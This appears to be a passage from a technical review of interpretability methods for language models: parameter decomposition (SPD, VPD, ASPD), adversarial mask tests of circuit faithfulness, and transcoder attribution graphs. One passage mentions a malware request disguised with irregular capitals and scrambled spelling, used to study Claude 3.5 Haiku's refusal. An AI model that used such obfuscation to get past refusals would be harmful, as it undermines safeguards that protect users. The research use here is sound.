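Each subcomponent's mask m_c can take any value from g to 1, so if g is 0.95, training removes at most 5% of the subcomponent. The network then runs with the masked weights, Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and a reconstruction loss measures how much its output differs from the original network's.

SPD applies this loss in two ways: masking all the matrices together, and masking one at a time while the others stay intact. A faithfulness loss keeps the unmasked sum close to W. With only these losses, every importance could be 1 and nothing would be removed, so a fourth loss pushes the importances down by penalizing the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. A subcomponent should then keep a high importance only where removing it would damage the output.

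SPD solved the toy models used for APD and some harder ones:

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Correct directions, lengths 11% too small | Correct directions, lengths within 1% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Correct directions, lengths 6–7% too small | Correct directions, lengths within about 1% |
| The same two models with an added copying matrix | Failed | Solved |
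| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | Functions mostly separated, some mixed | Functions separated |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons in two layers | More mixing | Functions separated |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | Struggled | Functions separated |

In the third row, the added matrix passes on its input unchanged. In the pentagon model it acts on only two dimensions, so two rank-one pieces are enough, however many features pass through it. SPD used two of the 20 pieces available.

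The two methods disagreed about the 100-function model, which was supposed to have a known answer. Both found one piece per function in the matrix that leads into the neurons. In the matrix that leads out, APD found about 100 pieces, one per function, while SPD found 50 that were all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. The experimenters had chosen the functions, but training had determined how the weights computed them, and Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure in advance which result was right. They concluded that APD's was wrong because k had been poorly chosen.

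They also gave two reasons why SPD was less fragile than APD. APD trained only the top k components on each input, so a component left out by mistake received no correction from that input. In SPD, nearly every subcomponent has a mask above zero, so training can still correct a wrong prediction of its importance. SPD's sparsity penalty also applies to the importances rather than the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink the subcomponents.

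The strength of that penalty still matters. When the penalty was too strong in the 100-function model, SPD split the outgoing matrix into about 100 pieces instead of 50. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a mathematical error that let importances fall below zero. Results for the models with more than one layer also varied with the random starting point, for reasons that remained unclear.

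A more basic limitation for text was that each importance network received only one number as input, which measured how strongly the current activation pointed along V_c. The importance network had no information about the rest of the sequence or later layers, though either could determine whether the language model needed the subcomponent.

### Importances that depend on context

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, illustrate the problem with "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The two instances of "bank" can reach a value matrix as the same vector. An importance network that processes each position separately must then assign both the same importance, although the second is probably more relevant to what comes after "manager". They added a small attention layer to the importance network so that its prediction at one position could depend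 on other positions.

The test used a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, including a special token that appeared once at a random place and again at the end. The model had to repeat the token that followed the special token's first appearance. The standard solution is an induction circuit. In the first layer, the token after the special token attends to it and picks up information about the token before it. In the second layer, the final position attends to the token with that information and copies its identity.

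The decomposition could use up to 100 subcomponents in each matrix, but in the first layer it used one each for the queries, keys and values. In the second layer, it used one each for the queries and keys and 11 for the values, which have to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The subcomponents were active almost entirely at the positions where the circuit needs them.

Christensen and Smith tested the role of the first key subcomponent by withholding position information from the queries. Attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09, as expected if this step finds the previous position. The decomposed model nearly matched the original's outputs, and its second-layer attention pattern was also close (KL divergence 0.002). The first-layer pattern differed more (0.385), so similar outputs did not guarantee similar attention patterns.

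### A decomposition can invent its own computations

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small, but fitted the decomposition to only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". It used 96 active subcomponents in total. According to the listed settings, this run used an importance network that processes each position separately, so it doesn't test their attention-based version on natural text. The count of 96 also leaves out some of attention's computation, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every available position.

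Such a small data set allows a decomposition to match the model's output without describing how the model produces it. Most of GPT-2's weights are unnecessary for these two sentences, and training can rearrange them with little penalty. For example, it could create a subcomponent in the last layer that responds to the Tiger Woods sentence and writes "golf" straight to the output. A second subcomponent could contain the negative of the first, so the two cancel and the subcomponents still sum to the original weights. If the second has an importance of zero, a random mask will usually remove part of it, which leaves some of the invented shortcut in place.

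The subcomponents that GPT-2 uses in earlier layers can then also have importances of zero. The resulting decomposition is shorter than a correct one and still gives the right answer, so it scores well on both measures. Christensen and Smith often found many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere, which is a sign of this problem.

To address this, the researchers replaced only a random subset of the layers at each training step and left the others unchanged. An invented computation that spans several layers then can't depend on all of them being replaced together. If the last layer is left unchanged, the shortcut is absent, and the decomposed earlier layers have to pass on the information that the original last layer needs. If the last layer is replaced but the earlier ones are not, the shortcut has to work alongside the model's normal signals and may conflict with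 them. The researchers weighted these partial-replacement losses 100 times as heavily as the corresponding losses for replacing every layer.

More data also helps, because a shortcut that writes "golf" will usually harm predictions on other sentences.

The strongest evidence that this decomposition found mechanisms GPT-2 uses comes from edits to GPT-2 itself. In the first MLP, one subcomponent was active only for "Woods" and two others only for the "obe" of "Kobe" and for "Bryant". Removing the corresponding directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport. For Bryant, removing both directions had the greatest effect. A check on 100 other facts suggested the damage was fairly specific, and the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Because the edits changed the original model, a circuit that exists only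 in the decomposed copy can't explain their effect. The edits targeted only two facts, though, and don't establish that the other active subcomponents were equally faithful.

### The objective used on a whole language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. They applied it to the four-layer model described earlier, which they had trained on about 52 billion tokens of the Pile. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which contains about 39 million of its 67 million weights. They left this matrix out and decomposed the other 28 million weights.

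A single transformer replaces SPD's separate importance networks. It receives the input activations of all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every position. It can therefore use information from later layers and from anywhere in the text, including later positions, but this makes it a compute-intensive part of the method.

VPD also treats the correction term that makes the sum exact as a part of its own:

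Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Δ can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation that the subcomponents had failed to capture. To prevent this, VPD fixes the importance of Δ at zero and gives it a mask, as it does for the subcomponents. The network then has to produce nearly the same output when training removes any fraction of Δ. Another loss keeps Δ small, and by the end of training its entries were typically about 0.0015 in size.

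The full objective has five losses. In the formulas below, s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the n token positions in a training batch, N is the number of weights, and KL is the divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, averaged over the batch.

| Loss | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL, with each r drawn at random | 0.5 |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL, with r chosen to make it as large as possible | 0.5 |
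| Importance minimality | (1/n) Σ s_c | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/n) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c) | 0.0001 |
| Size of the remainder | (1/N) Σ Δ² | 10,000,000 |

The coefficients differ so widely because the losses they scale differ widely in size. The average squared error in the weights is only a few millionths and is multiplied by ten million, while the two minimality losses add up contributions from thousands of subcomponents.

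The stochastic loss comes from SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial loss because random masks can miss the rare combinations of removals that do the most damage. At each training step, both losses mask between one and all 24 matrices, chosen at random. This resembles Christensen and Smith's partial replacement, and it avoids SPD's separate runs for each matrix, which would take 24 passes through this model.

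The researchers trained the decomposition for 400,000 steps, covering about 13 billion tokens, and changed the exponent p steadily from 2 to 0.4. The purpose of the importance loss is to reduce the number of active subcomponents. Counting them directly would give training no gradient to follow, so the loss uses gᵖ instead. The table shows how the cost of an importance depends on p:

| Importance g | Cost at p = 2 | Cost at p = 0.4 |
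|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 2, small importances add almost nothing to the penalty, which makes training easier but leaves many subcomponents slightly active. At p = 0.4, even an importance of 0.01 adds noticeably to it, and training reduces the penalty most by pushing weak importances to zero. The penalty is then closer to a count of active subcomponents. Starting with the small exponent would make optimization much harder, so VPD lowers p gradually, and the number of active subcomponents falls over the course of training.

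A sparse autoencoder couldn't use an exponent of 2 in the same way, because the penalty would reward needless splitting. Splitting one activation of 1 into two of 0.5 would reduce the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. The SPD paper explains that causal importances avoid this problem. If both halves of a split subcomponent are necessary, each has an importance of about 1, so splitting doubles the penalty.

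### Two circuits in one subcomponent

A subcomponent can do more than one thing even though it must be rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation pointed along V_c and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

They explain the problem with a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight, and those in a group share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. Suppose eight circuits read the same direction v and write different directions u₁ to u₈. Their sum is

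u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + … + u₈vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈)vᵀ

which is itself a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore represent all eight circuits with one subcomponent, and the importance loss would give it no reason to separate them. Suppose each circuit is needed at 100 positions in a batch, never at the same position as another. The combined subcomponent is important at 800 positions. Eight separate subcomponents would be important at 100 positions each, which also adds up to 800.

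The frequency loss breaks this tie by charging more per use for a subcomponent that is important more often. With importances of 0 or 1, the costs before dividing by n are:

| | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, needed at 800 positions | 800 | 800 × log₂ 801 ≈ 7,717 |
| Eight subcomponents, each needed at 100 positions | 800 | 800 × log₂ 101 ≈ 5,327 |

Separating the circuits now lowers the total loss. If the eight circuits were always needed together, each separate subcomponent would be important at all 800 positions. Separating them would then multiply both losses by eight, so keeping them as one subcomponent would give a lower total loss.

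The logarithm can be justified in terms of description length. A small error in a subcomponent's numbers affects the output wherever that subcomponent matters, so a frequently used one has to be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of its frequency. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one. In their experience, setting the coefficient too low produced fewer subcomponents, which had more unrelated roles.

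The penalty can't separate circuits that are all in use at every position, because splitting them doesn't make any of them rarer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that many such circuits in the same layer would be hard for the method to tell apart. The method can still find a single mechanism that is nearly always active. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent account for a general tendency to attend to the previous token.

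### The resulting decomposition

The decomposition could use up to 9,728 subcomponents in each layer. The matrix leading into the MLP neurons had 3,072 and the matrix leading out had 3,584. In attention, the query and key matrices had 512 each, and the value and output matrices had 1,024 each. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as in use if its average importance was above one millionth, and as active at a position if its importance there was above zero.

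| Layer | Subcomponents allowed | In use | Active per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, a position needs about 2% of the subcomponents in use, or between eight and nine per matrix. The second layer has far fewer than the others.

The subcomponents in use can't alone add up to the original weights. Each of the 24 matrices has up to 768 independent directions, and an exact sum needs at least one rank-one subcomponent per direction. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, the six in the second layer would need 4,608 subcomponents, but that layer has only 848 in use. The rest of its weights must lie in Δ or in subcomponents that the importance network almost never marks as necessary. If the importances are reliable,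 the model can do without many directions in its weights on nearly all text.

A mechanism can also require several subcomponents in different matrices. In SPD's toy models the grouping was obvious, but for a language model it has to be worked out. Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merge pairs, looking for the grouping with the lowest cost:

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

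Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important, rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in it, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes large groups. Two pieces that nearly always occur together have a shorter description as one group. The procedure compares importances only at the same position, so it can miss a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that work together at different positions. The researchers rarely used the groups because they found most subcomponents interpretable individually.

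VPD removed the need to guess how many parts an input uses, but it still needs tuning. For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues expect to adjust six settings, especially the importance coefficient and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary. If the importance coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Without known mechanisms to check against, the researchers have to judge the coefficient by how well the decomposition reconstructs the model and how few subcomponents are active.

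### Learning from each matrix directly

VPD learns about an inner matrix largely through changes in the model's final output. In a deeper model, this signal has to travel back through many layers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, instead train a decomposition to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. For an input x, the reconstructed output is

ŷ = Σ g_c (V_c·x) U_c

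and the loss is the squared difference between ŷ and Wx. Each g_c is either 0 or 1. It depends on a feature in a sparse autoencoder, which trains at the same time on the model's residual stream. Every weight component is therefore paired with an activation feature that switches it on and off. The researchers call the method activation-supported parameter decomposition, or ASPD.

They tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 active components. For each component, they gave a language model four pieces of text on which that component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 62% for ASPD components and 20% for VPD components, which is the rate expected from guessing. The VPD components also overlapped much more in where they were active. Adding the local reconstruction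 loss to VPD improved its components, but they remained less interpretable than ASPD's.

This is a poor result for VPD on a larger model, though tuning may partly explain it, since VPD needs new settings for each model. ASPD also drops the VPD losses that make the components add up to the original weights and that test whether unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these losses out because they had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. A good ASPD reconstruction therefore shows that the components imitate the original matrix on the sampled text, but they may not be parts of it.

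## When can a part of the model be called unused?

In the four-layer model, the importance network marks an average of 205 subcomponents per position as necessary and treats the rest as unused. Whether they are unused depends on how one tests them. Suppose two parts add to the same output, one contributing +3 and the other −3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so neither part seems to matter, but removing only one changes the output by 3.

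Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts as important in this case. By their standard, a set of parts is unused on an input only if removing any selection of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged. This is a much stricter test than removing the whole set at once, which takes a single run of the model. At a typical position, about 9,770 of the subcomponents in use are supposedly unneeded, which gives 2^9,770 possible subsets.

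Some researchers would leave out parts that cancel. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe a small logical network that combines its components with XOR, which cancels two copies of the same signal. One component outputs the correct answer, x₂, and two others both output x₁. A circuit of all three fails if any one is missing, but works if both copies of x₁ are missing. Hadad and colleagues conclude that the circuit is larger than necessary and prefer the single component x₂. By the standard of Bushnaq and colleagues, the copies are important because the network runs both and its output depends on their cancelling. The larger circuit better predicts the effects of editing the network, though the smaller one is a shorter account of how to get the answer.

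### A lookup table that reproduces every output

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to show why removing all the unneeded parts together is too weak a test. They invent one component for each training text and mark it as important only on that text. Each component is a full set of weights, chosen so that the network gives its original output for that text when it runs on this component alone. They then add a last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others, and mark it as never important.

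The components now add up exactly to the original weights. Each text needs only one of them, and removing all the others leaves the output unchanged. But the decomposition doesn't explain how the network computes its outputs, because building it requires only the outputs themselves. It also gives no information about new text.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter test rules this out. Suppose the network computes 2x and the data contain three inputs. The lookup table has three components of weight 2, one per input, and a leftover component of −4. On the input x = 1, the correct output is 2:

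| Components left in place | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The input's own component | 2 | 2 |
| Its own and one other input's | 4 | 4 |
| Its own and the leftover | −2 | −2 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

The table gives the right output when all the supposedly unused components are present or all are absent, but not when only some are present. A correct decomposition has one component of weight 2, which is important on all three inputs.

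The same test discourages a milder fault, where a decomposition replaces one general mechanism with many narrow versions, each fitted to a particular activation vector. The output can be right when only one version is active, but if some of the others stay in place, their contributions add up to an output that is too large and points in the wrong direction.

### Adding up explanations of single inputs

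Removal in any combination also allows researchers to merge their explanations. Suppose the parts in a set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. Any part that belongs only to S₂ is unused on x₁, so leaving it in place there should make no difference:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)

f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

Here f(x | S) is the network's output on x when it runs with only the parts in S.

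Bushnaq and colleagues identified 150 subcomponents involved in predicting "her" in "The princess lost her crown", and 160 involved in predicting "his" in "The prince lost his crown". The two sets share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, so together they contain 215. If both explanations are right, the network should still make both predictions with all 215 in place. A researcher could then add more sentences, and eventually other kinds of text, until the explanation covered the whole model.

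The lookup table fails as soon as any components are merged, because combining the components for two inputs doubles the output. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their own decomposition is robust enough for this kind of merging on a large scale.

### Why random masks miss the worst cases

Testing every combination is impossible, so training has to sample them. SPD, the predecessor of VPD, used only random masks, which was enough for many toy models. A toy decomposition can reproduce the original output almost exactly. If the error averaged over all random masks is zero, it must be zero for every mask, because errors can't be negative and they change smoothly as the masks change.

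A language-model decomposition always leaves some error, so a small average can hide masks with very large errors. If one mask in a million produced a KL divergence of 40 nats, it would add only 0.00004 nats to the average. The VPD decomposition averages about 0.24 nats under the random masks used in training, so a contribution that small would be undetectable.

Random masks also have similar averages when there are many parts. If 10,000 unneeded parts each receive a mask drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average mask is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. Training with random masks therefore almost never removes nearly all of the unneeded parts at once, as a researcher does when running only the important parts. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition in the same way but without the adversarial loss. It predicted text less well, especially when the masks removed most of each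 unneeded part. An adversarial search could also find masks that made its output worse than random.

### Searching for bad masks

VPD uses projected gradient ascent to search for damaging masks. The search starts from some set of masks and calculates how a slight change in each mask would affect the error. It then moves every mask in the direction that increases the error, resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and repeats. It can change a part's mask only within the range that the part's importance allows.

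For the parts that contribute +3 and −3, with masks a and b, the squared error is 9(a − b)². Two steps of size 0.1 are enough to find the worst case:

| | Mask on the +3 part | Mask on the −3 part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| After one step | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| After two steps | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Random masks would give an average squared error of 1.5.

A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD takes three search steps per batch and carries the masks over to the next batch. Training could in principle produce a decomposition that keeps this continuing search stuck at masks that do little damage. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore started a new search with more steps, ran it on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, and measured the masked model's KL divergence from the original. The last column below converts each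 divergence into the probability that the masked model would give to a token the original was certain of, if the divergence were the same at every position.

| Search steps | KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

After 20 steps, the text that the masked model generates is still partly coherent. For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8 nats. By 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that, which means it assigns high probability to tokens that the original model rates as very unlikely. Masking some combinations of supposedly unused parts can therefore destroy the model's output.

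Every row uses the same decomposition, and only the search improves. Gradient ascent can stop before it reaches the worst masks, so even 40.2 is a lower limit on the damage they could do.

### Why complete robustness asks too much

When a network packs many circuits into the same neurons, circuits that are idle on an input still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each add +0.001 or −0.001 at random. The contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1 in magnitude. Removing a random selection of these circuits changes the sum very little. But an adversary that removes only the negative contributions leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to about 5.

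Under a completely strict test, these circuits would count as important even though the network hardly uses them. The problem grows with model size, because the ordinary sum increases with the square root of the number of circuits, while the adversary's sum increases in proportion to the number. With a million idle circuits, the ordinary sum would be about 1 and the adversary's about 500.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch systematic faults without penalizing this kind of noise. A fault in the decomposition should cause errors on many inputs, whereas the noise from an idle circuit may be positive on one input and negative on another. Their evaluation therefore requires the search to use the same masks for every sequence in a batch. In the example, a mask that removes all the negative contributions on one input removes an arbitrary half of the circuits on another, leaving noise of only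 about 0.07. Even the best single mask for 128 unrelated inputs would shift their average output by only about 0.35. The search can still exploit some noise, so the large divergences after 160 steps may not come entirely from faults in the decomposition.

Hadad and colleagues instead let the adversary replace activations outside a circuit only with values that the full network could produce on some input within a chosen range. They then use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for every such replacement, which gradient ascent cannot do. They demonstrated the method on vision models, where extremely small changes were enough to break circuits found by sampling.

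Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition has to be. They suggest considering which parts a researcher might realistically remove, and on what text. For example, someone might erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter in biology texts. The model should then behave as before on other subjects. Masks chosen for this edit are unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated sentence, and if they did, the edit would fail on that sentence but probably not on many others.

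This reasoning is more convincing for edits that a person selects than for edits found by an optimizer, which might find the same damaging combinations as the adversary. The reasoning also doesn't show that explanations can be merged. Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing this more directly with a search that concentrates on combinations of parts that are important for other inputs in the batch, since merging would leave those parts in place.

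The current test may also be too strict because it treats every rank-one subcomponent separately. If the +3 and −3 parts belonged to one larger mechanism, it would be reasonable to remove them only as a pair. VPD groups subcomponents after training, so it can't account for these relationships during training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

### Are circuits found with weaker tests wrong?

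Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a large share of published work on circuits has the same weakness, because it looks for small sets of parts without testing them against adversarial masks. Their evidence comes from pruning their own decomposition for particular predictions. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They pruned the subcomponents in two ways and measured the probability of "her" under different masks:

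| | Pruned without masks on the discarded parts | Pruned with random and adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| All others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others masked at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others masked by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they also produce it in "The lady lost her crown". But they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Pruning with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents and did no better against an adversary.

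The difference between 6 and 150 overstates the effect of adversarial masks, because the smaller set came from a run with a sparsity penalty about 11 times as strong. In a second example, closing an angle bracket, the penalty was only twice as strong and the counts were 14 and 158. Both pruning runs rewarded a high probability for the chosen word, not agreement with the original model's probabilities, so it means little that the six subcomponents score higher than the original model. The larger set scores even higher.

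A search on a single prompt can't share masks across many inputs, so it may exploit noise. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues let the search choose masks only for subcomponents that were already important somewhere in the prompt.

The bracket example provides better evidence because it includes a comparison with the original model. Removing the relevant output subcomponents of the second attention layer from that model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. After the same removal from the 158-part circuit, the probability stayed near 1 if all the discarded parts were absent, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks. Of the two circuit tests, only the adversarial one showed how much the prediction depended on this layer.

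These results are a reason to doubt small circuits that have passed only one test, but they don't show that published circuits are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues examined a few predictions in one small model and used their own subcomponents, while many circuit studies use neurons, attention heads or the connections between them.

The usual test in those studies replaces everything outside the circuit at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses each neuron's average activation as the replacement and defines the circuit's faithfulness as

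(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every neuron replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. The paper also replaces the circuit itself and checks that performance collapses, which can reveal missing parts. Neither measurement tests mixtures of the parts outside the circuit.

The choice of replacement matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists alternatives to the average, including zero, the activation from a different prompt, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. Parameter decomposition avoids this choice because it removes pieces of the weights, and the network then computes the resulting activations.

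*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also found that circuits can pass with one replacement and fail with another. When the researchers switched from activations taken from altered prompts to average activations, some circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well after such changes generally kept most of the model's connections. The adversarially pruned circuits of Bushnaq and colleagues are similarly larger.

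*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits seemed to work slightly better on the group of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the researchers replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but in no model when they used averages, and it vanished or reversed when they used zeros. The apparent specialization therefore came from the choice of replacement values in the test.

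Testing parts one at a time can also make them look unimportant when they matter together, which is the opposite of the error in the +3 and −3 example. In *Circuit Condensation*, only 15% of a circuit's connections mattered individually on a task of choosing the right name. Cutting all of the circuit's connections lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

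Backup parts create an ambiguity that even adversarial masks don't remove. Suppose a model produces the correct output with either of two parts, or with both. A decomposition can mark one as important and the other as unused, and no permitted mask will expose a problem, because the important part always stays in place. Swapping the two labels would work equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for a related situation, in which two circuits with few connections in common both preserve performance on a task. "Unused" in VPD therefore means unneeded as long as the important parts remain.

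*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also defends a weaker test on practical grounds. The researchers checked their circuits using average activations, and acknowledged that the circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. If a researcher claims that only one property of an activation matters, this standard requires that replacing the activation with any ordinary value that has the same property leaves performance unchanged. The researchers found even part of this standard much harder to meet, and argued that using averages loses only a modest amount of faithfulness. Averages also gave more complete circuits than activations from other prompts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* disputes how well these circuits reflect what the models compute.

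Cao and colleagues left out VPD's removal tests, which is the closest thing to a reply to Bushnaq and colleagues. But a component can score well on Cao and colleagues' measure of interpretability even if the model doesn't use it in the way its label suggests.

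## How much behaviour survives when every layer is replaced at once?

If a decomposition describes a whole language model, the model should still predict text when all the decomposed layers run together. This is a harder test than replacing one layer at a time, because each layer's errors become part of the next layer's input.

The total error depends on how each layer treats the errors it receives. Suppose each replaced layer adds an error of 1% and multiplies the error already in the stream by a factor g. After n layers, the total in percent is 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹:

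| Factor g | After 4 layers | After 18 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 4.6% | 46% |

This is only a sketch because real errors point in many directions and can partly cancel. It also assumes that each layer adds the same error whatever its input, but a transcoder may do worse on distorted activations than on the original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each MLP in their four-layer model. Replacing a single MLP raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 nats on average, so four separate increases would add up to 0.52–0.76 nats. Replacing all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99 nats. In such a shallow model, the sum of the separate increases therefore accounts for most of the total, and the rest comes from errors affecting one another.

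Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on their 18-layer model. They replaced all the MLPs with their largest cross-layer transcoder and kept the original attention blocks. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be quite different.

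### Adding the errors back

Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues don't use the free-running replacement to explain individual prompts. They first run the original model on the prompt and record the error at every layer and position:

e = y − ŷ

A local replacement model replaces the MLPs with transcoders and adds back each error e = y − ŷ as a constant, where y is the MLP's true output on a given prompt and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction. It also keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at their original values. It gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but this agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because the constants would guarantee it for any features.

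The constants matter when a researcher changes something. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the features account for 4 of it, so the error term is 1. Switching off a feature that contributes 3 lowers the local replacement's output to 2. In the original model, the same change might also affect whatever produced the remaining 1, but the replacement keeps that part fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how tokens and features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Each error term appears as an error node, which can influence later features but has no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a feature's causes back past it.

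They use two scores to measure how much the errors leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the tokens without meeting an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the scores were:

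| Method | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores differ far more because the influence lost to errors compounds with each step of a path. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence survives each step with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with per-layer transcoders, then about 60% and 40% survive paths of those lengths. Both figures are close to the reported scores, so the cross-layer transcoder's advantage seems to come mainly from its shorter paths, which may not be the ones the original model uses.

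The full graphs are too large to inspect, so people read smaller diagrams that leave out more. For one prompt about an acronym, reducing the graph to 55 nodes lowered its completeness to 0.70.

Errors can also concentrate in the text that researchers most want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request disguised with irregular capitals and scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

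Even with the errors added back, the local replacement can respond to changes differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Agreement in direction declined gradually, but the size of the effects could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Adding the errors back as constants therefore corrects the output on one prompt, but new errors still accumulate across layers when activations are changed.

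### Running a language model on its important subcomponents

In parameter decomposition, the remainder Δ has a similar role to the error terms, since it holds whatever the subcomponents fail to capture of the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues left Δ out when they measured how well the decomposed model predicts text. The table gives the loss with all 24 attention and MLP matrices in decomposed form:

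| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random masks on the unneeded ones | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
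| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

Running the model on only its important subcomponents raises its perplexity from about 15 to about 19. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

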